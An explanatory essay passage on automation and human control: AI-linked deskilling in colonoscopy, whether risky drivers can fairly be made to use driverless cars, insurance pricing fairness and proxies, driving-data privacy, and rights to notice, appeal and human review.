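Every way of splitting cases assumes that doctors will stay as good as they were when someone measured their errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres then did some examinations with AI and some without.

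The study compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.5 to 10.5). Like the airline pilots who had trouble when their automation was off, the doctors may have come to rely on the machine to direct their attention.

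But three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and there are other possible explanations. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the original level, which suggests something besides the loss of unaided skill had changed.

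If the skill loss is real, its importance depends on what the doctor still has to do. A hospital where AI is always running can tolerate some decline in unaided detection, as long as detection with AI stays high. The decline matters more under deferral, because the doctor works alone on the cases the machine can't handle.

Which cases the machine takes will also affect which skills fade. Radiologists who see only suspicious scans may lose their sense of how varied normal ones look, and trainees usually learn on easy cases before hard ones. If the machine takes the hard cases instead, doctors will get little practice at the work a hospital would most need them to do if the machine failed.

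A hospital could reduce both problems by sending a random 5% of cases to doctors working without AI and having the machine assess the same cases separately. Doctors would keep some practice on every kind of case. The hospital would also learn how often the doctors and the machine are each wrong now, so it could update the triage scores instead of relying on error rates from before the machine was introduced. Where a mistake could be serious, the hospital could compare the two answers before anyone acts on them.

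## Is it fair to take control away because of predicted risk?

Taking control away because of predicted risk can be fair, because other people have a claim not to be hit by a dangerous driver, whether or not that driver has crashed before. But the prediction should rest mainly on how the person drives, and the person needs a way to challenge it and regain control. Age, postcode and credit score are much weaker grounds, since a rule based on them restricts many safe drivers for the risk posed by others like them.

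### Conduct, scores and groups

A court that orders a speed limiter after a conviction relies on *proven conduct*. The driver knew the rule, could have obeyed it and had a chance to dispute the charge, so a restriction that fits the offence seems fair. The people at risk from speeding have more reason to complain than the driver does, because the court can't protect them until the police catch someone speeding.

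A *monitored score* allows earlier action. It is also based on the person's own driving, but it measures signs of danger rather than wrongdoing. A driver may brake hard because a child ran into the road, and a nurse may drive late at night because of hospital shifts. Of the drivers Mao and colleagues' best model ranked in the riskiest tenth, 39% had no crash. Some of those drivers were probably lucky, but an agency that took control from everyone in the riskiest tenth would also restrict some careful people.

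Someone restricted because of group membership may have done nothing dangerous. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drivers over 80 are dangerous. Stopping all of them from driving restricts 900 safe people. A road test that fails 80% of the dangerous drivers and 10% of the safe ones would restrict only 90 safe people, though it would miss 20 dangerous ones. Age is therefore a better reason to require a road test than to stop someone from driving.

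Restrictions on new drivers are easier to defend than restrictions based on old age, race or sex, because every driver faces them at first and they end. A restriction that begins at age 80 usually lasts for the rest of a person's life, and one based on race or sex would burden the same people from the start.

A driver with failing eyesight can be as dangerous to a pedestrian as a reckless one, so blame matters less for prevention than for punishment. A licensing agency that wants to prevent crashes can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court, as long as the restriction is mild. A rough risk score is enough to justify a speed warning, which barely inconveniences a wrongly flagged driver. Taking away someone's right to drive requires much better evidence, because they could lose their job.

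### Would everyone have a duty to stop driving?

In a 2017 paper that Monash University (2018) submitted to Australia's National Transport Commission, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that driving will eventually become wrong for everyone. In their view, once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, a person who drives is the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, and the law should forbid human driving.

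Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey give the argument in more detail in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2024). They assume that driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well and impose less risk on others. Their main principle is that if two ways of reaching a goal are equally available, about equally effective and similar in cost, people must not choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others.

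One defense of taking control away because of predicted risk is a comparison with drunk driving. Waiting for a sober driver is a nuisance, but strangers' safety matters more. Giving up the pleasure of driving is also a modest sacrifice, and enthusiasts could still drive on a racetrack.

Bhargava and Berkey judge cost separately for each person. A trip that costs 25% more may be a modest burden for someone rich but not for someone poor, so only the rich person would have a duty to pay it. But they treat the risk of driving as the same for everyone. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, the machine crashed twice per million miles, while 80 of the drivers each crashed only once. The machine is more dangerous for those 80, so the same principle would require them to keep driving and only the other 20 to stop.

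Sparrow and Howard recognise part of this problem. They note that if a machine is safer than the average driver but not safer than most drivers, someone who cares only about total harm would introduce it, while someone who objects to endangering careful people for the benefit of others would wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Selective automation avoids much of this conflict because careful drivers don't have to switch to a machine that drives less safely than they do. Sparrow and Howard expect the conflict to be brief because they think machines will soon surpass the best drivers too.

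Whether someone has a duty to stop driving depends on how much extra risk makes driving wrong. Suppose a self-driving car crashes 0.5 times per million miles and each person drives 10,000 miles a year. A driver who crashes once per million miles adds one crash every 200 years, while one who crashes twenty times adds one about every five years. Bhargava and Berkey suggest that even 5% or 10% more risk is significant, so both drivers would have a duty to stop. But people routinely accept small, avoidable risks from each other, such as those from joggers on a busy pavement. If the duty depends on the number of extra crashes, it is much stronger for the more dangerous driver.

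In *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?*, the philosopher Dennis Cooley of the North Dakota University System argues that only high-risk drivers have such a duty. People who repeatedly drive drunk might have to use a fully self-driving car, while average drivers could choose. New drivers might have to use driver assistance, but not full automation, because they need to learn to drive.

Bhargava and Berkey give a better reason to include careful drivers when they compare automation with vaccination. They cite estimates that automation would save 1,100 American lives a year if 10% of cars were automated, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each extra percentage point would save about 110 lives a year at first and about 300 later, because automated cars can coordinate with one another. A careful driver who refused to switch would deny other people part of that benefit. But these are forecasts, and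 much of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on everyone taking part, since Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in traffic that is still mostly human.

Bhargava and Berkey would begin by banning sales of new ordinary cars but would let people keep the ones they have, because many couldn't afford to replace them. The average American vehicle is more than 12 years old, according to the law review article *Regulating Robotaxis*, so a sales ban would leave many reckless drivers at the wheel for years. An order that applied only to reckless drivers could start much sooner.

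### Liberty, dependence and trust

Many liberals interpret John Stuart Mill's harm principle as allowing the state to restrict only conduct that violates the rights of others. A defender of driving can argue that ordinary drivers violate nobody's rights. Most people think it's fine to drive for fun, even though staying at home would pose almost no risk to others. Driving to work instead of taking a driverless car adds less risk than driving for fun instead of staying at home, since the driverless car would pose some risk too. So if driving for fun is permissible, driving to work should be as well.

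Bhargava and Berkey would reject the argument's starting point, because they think that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong. The argument also works only when the risk is small, so even people who accept it can support restrictions on dangerous drivers, such as those who crash twenty times as often as careful drivers.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *How Self-Driving Cars Threaten Autonomy* defends a "right to drive". In response to a similar worry, the R Street Institute says that what matters is being able to move without permission, not who is driving. By that standard, a driverless car gives a blind person more freedom. But someone who can travel only when a company accepts the booking has less freedom than someone with a car.

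Ordinary drivers also depend on others, including carmakers, fuel suppliers and the people who maintain the roads, as *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* (2021) points out. But drivers can usually choose between several carmakers and fuel stations. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that a single company could come to dominate driverless transport, and recommends transparent fares that don't vary from rider to rider. This protection would be especially important for people under a court order, who couldn't go back to driving if fares rose.

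Driving also has social value. In *A Future without Human Driving*, Seidman and Gaon (2020) favour gradually banning it, but describe it as one of the most widely shared human experiences, in which all kinds of people have to accommodate one another. Selective automation lets most people keep this experience, but may also stigmatise those who lose it. The stigma would probably be weaker if many good drivers also chose to let the car drive.

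Many people also distrust self-driving cars. In a 2022 British survey that Cooley cites, only 18% were comfortable with cars that were merely as safe as the average driver. Some of this distrust may be misplaced, but a compulsory programme should still meet a higher standard of evidence than a taxi service, because its passengers haven't chosen the risk. Bhargava and Berkey argue that automation only reduces risks that drivers already face. Drivers do already risk the same injuries, but automation adds new causes, such as faulty software updates, that passengers can't guard against by being careful.

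### Who should pay for high risk?

An insurer can make manual driving expensive without forbidding it, so fair pricing matters too. A premium is *actuarially fair* if it equals the customer's expected claims. *Solidarity* means that people with different risks share the cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes subsidies for high-risk or poor customers from the sharing of bad luck, which is part of all insurance. For example, two equally safe drivers pay the same premium, and both premiums help pay for a crash by either driver.

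Donahue and Barocas (2021), in *Better Together?*, compare a person who can afford only an old car, which a crash is more likely to destroy, with a person who drives recklessly. Both cost the insurer more, but it seems fairer to charge extra for recklessness, because the driver can control it. Equal premiums also give reckless people less reason to take care and may lead low-risk customers to leave, although they note that the loss of low-risk customers has been less serious in practice than in theory.

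Compromises between the two are also possible. In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) require that, among customers who differ only in a sensitive trait such as sex, the lowest premium be at least a fraction α of the highest. Suppose expected claims are $500 per woman and $700 per man, with equal numbers of each. If α is 0.9, premiums of $570 for women and $630 for men would satisfy the rule and cover the expected claims. If α is 1, everyone pays $600.

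Solidarity can make roads more dangerous if it makes dangerous driving cheaper. In the earlier insurance example, the risky driver saved $1,400 a year by letting the car drive, but would save nothing under a flat premium. An insurer could help this driver and keep the incentive by paying a fixed rebate, whether the person or the car drives. A $500 rebate would lower the annual cost of manual driving from $2,000 to $1,500 and of automated driving from $600 to $100, so automation would still save the driver $1,400. The rebate should depend on something like income, so that nobody can earn it by driving badly.

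### Proxies for race and sex

A *proxy* is a fact that can be used to infer another, as a postcode can be used to infer race. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that removing race or sex from a pricing model may not remove its influence, because the model can infer it from neutral facts that are proxies for it.

In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. The ban took effect in December 2012 and applies even if statistics show that one sex makes more claims. But insurers can still use factors that correlate with sex, according to *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026).

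An audit of Italian car insurance quotes, *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), found no consistent advantage for either sex but found differences by birthplace. Residents of Milan paid an average of €128 less than residents of Naples. If Naples has more crashes, the higher price may be actuarially fair, but it is a poor basis for deciding whose driving to automate. Dangerous roads raise the risk for automated cars as well as human drivers, so a careful driver in Naples may gain little from automation.

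California limits car insurers' use of proxies by setting which facts count most. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must give the most weight to a customer's driving record, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience. California also bans them from using credit scores and, since 2019, sex. Insurers can use a device to check mileage but not to score how someone drives. The ban on scoring protects privacy, but it also prevents a careful 19-year-old from using a good driving score to get a lower price.

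In most US states, insurers can use credit scores because people with low scores make more claims. A low score may reflect a lost job rather than bad driving, and it may also be a proxy for race. Analysts can test whether it is a proxy by fitting a model of claims with and without race. If adding race shrinks the effect of the credit score, the score was partly standing in for race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that Colorado's insurance regulator proposed such a test in 2023 and that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the same logic in 2007. The FTC found that credit scores also predicted claims within racial groups, so they were not just a proxy. But Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, so using scores tended to raise their premiums.

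Such tests are hard to do well. Auditors often lack data on race and have to infer it, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that this can distort the results. Corrections can go wrong too. In one dataset that *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) examined, young, low-risk women subsidised both higher-risk women and low-risk men under some models that adjusted for sex.

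### How one threshold can produce unequal errors

A risk score can mean the same thing in two groups and still wrongly flag safe people more often in one of them. Suppose that in both groups, half of the drivers a score flags will crash in the next ten years, compared with a tenth of those it doesn't flag. If group A has a larger share of high-risk drivers, the score will also flag a larger share of that group's safe drivers.

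| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged drivers | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged drivers who will crash | 200 | 50 |
| Unflagged drivers who will crash | 60 | 90 |
| Drivers who won't crash | 740 | 860 |
| Share of drivers who won't crash but are flagged | 27% | 6% |

Among drivers who won't crash, those in group A are more than four times as likely as those in group B to lose control of the car to automation, even though the agency used the same threshold for everyone and a flag was equally reliable in both groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that such measures of fairness often conflict.

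The agency could lower group A's rate of false flags to 6% by acting on a random 86 of the group's 400 flagged drivers. But 157 more people who will crash would then keep control of their cars. If people mostly drive near home, many of these drivers' victims would also belong to group A, so equalizing error rates could harm the group it is meant to protect.

It would be better to find out why more drivers in group A are high-risk. If they drive older cars or use more dangerous roads, better brakes or safer junctions might help more than taking away control. A more accurate test would also wrongly flag fewer safe drivers without leaving a larger number of dangerous ones in control.

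The agency also needs to check that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. If police stop people in group A more often for the same driving, a score that counts tickets will exaggerate that group's risk. The agency should then correct the score, because it treats equally dangerous people differently.

### Who gets the driving data

Driving data that can show someone drives well can also reveal where they sleep, worship or see a doctor. The FTC accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, and of selling data on their location and driving without proper consent. Insurers used the data to set prices and refuse cover. In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order banning General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

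Texas sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025, alleging that the company had paid app makers to include software that tracked more than 45 million Americans through their phones. Among major car brands, 84% shared or sold customers' data and 92% gave customers no rights over it, according to research cited by the Texas Public Policy Foundation.

Secret scoring is unfair even when the score is accurate, because people can't correct mistakes or improve their driving if they don't know about the score. A programme that assigns control could also work with much less data. The car could calculate the score itself and send the agency only the result, not a record of where the person went. If the driver appealed, the car could release the details of the disputed trips.

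### Who bears the costs and the risks

It seems fair to make reckless drivers pay for a machine their conduct made necessary, if they can afford it. Someone with failing eyesight has done nothing wrong, and everyone gains from safer roads, so there is a good case for the public to pay at least part of the cost.

Without financial help, an order to stop driving can hurt poor people much more than rich people, who can pay for robotaxis. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that driving an old used car may for a while cost less than travelling the same distance by robotaxi, and supports subsidies for people with low incomes. Suppose the old car costs 50 cents a mile and the robotaxi $1.50. Someone who travels 8,000 miles a year would then pay $12,000 instead of $4,000. A poor person who couldn't pay the extra $8,000 might have to give up work.

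Automation can also move physical risk from one group to another. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites the example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians who never chose to use it are worse off. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that automation should not increase the risk for any category of road user.

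That is a sensible aim for designers, but it is too strict as a condition for using the machine at all, because regulators who divide people into small enough groups will nearly always find one whose risk has risen. Waymo's record on pedestrians is encouraging, but a smaller group, such as wheelchair users or road workers, could still face a higher risk, so regulators should check these groups separately.

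Koopman and Widen also warn about a *risk subsidy*, in which other safety equipment hides the automation's danger. If an automated car has emergency brakes and the average car doesn't, the automated car may crash less often even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off. Before a court orders someone to give up driving, it should know whether emergency brakes alone would prevent more crashes than emergency brakes and automation together.

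A good average record doesn't excuse a particular mistake. A person who has saved many lives is still responsible for running a red light and killing someone. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer to the same standard when its software does this. That seems especially important when a court has required the passenger to use the car.

### Notice, appeal and human review

American drivers already have some protection against losing their licences unfairly. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia planned to suspend the licence of an uninsured clergyman after a child rode a bicycle into his car. The US Supreme Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether he might be liable for the crash. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), however, the Court allowed Massachusetts to suspend a driver's licence without a prior hearing after he refused a breath test, because he could get a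 hearing promptly afterwards. A similar rule would make sense for automation, allowing an agency to take control away at once when the danger is urgent and the evidence clear, but otherwise requiring it to hear the driver first.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It permits them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human review and contest the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a company that sells driving scores might have to meet these rules if insurers or licensing agencies mostly follow its scores.

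The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classifies as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. High-risk uses include helping judges apply the law and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. Most rules for AI in cars come from separate vehicle-safety laws, so the Act doesn't itself require a human to be ready to take over a driverless car.

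These oversight duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. But since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. That ban reflects the same principle as preferring proven conduct over group membership.

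Human review is most useful when the reviewer can consider facts the system lacks, such as a dashcam video showing that the driver braked hard to avoid a deer. A reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for a better decision. The notice should therefore tell drivers which events counted against them, so they know what to dispute.

People who no longer drive produce no new evidence about their driving, so a bad score could keep them from regaining control indefinitely. A speed limiter avoids this problem because the person still drives, and their record can improve in everything except speeding. For someone in a driverless car, the order should have an end date or allow a road test after a fixed period. The test should use the standard that applied when the order was issued. If the standard rose whenever the machine improved, a driver could become much safer and still never qualify.
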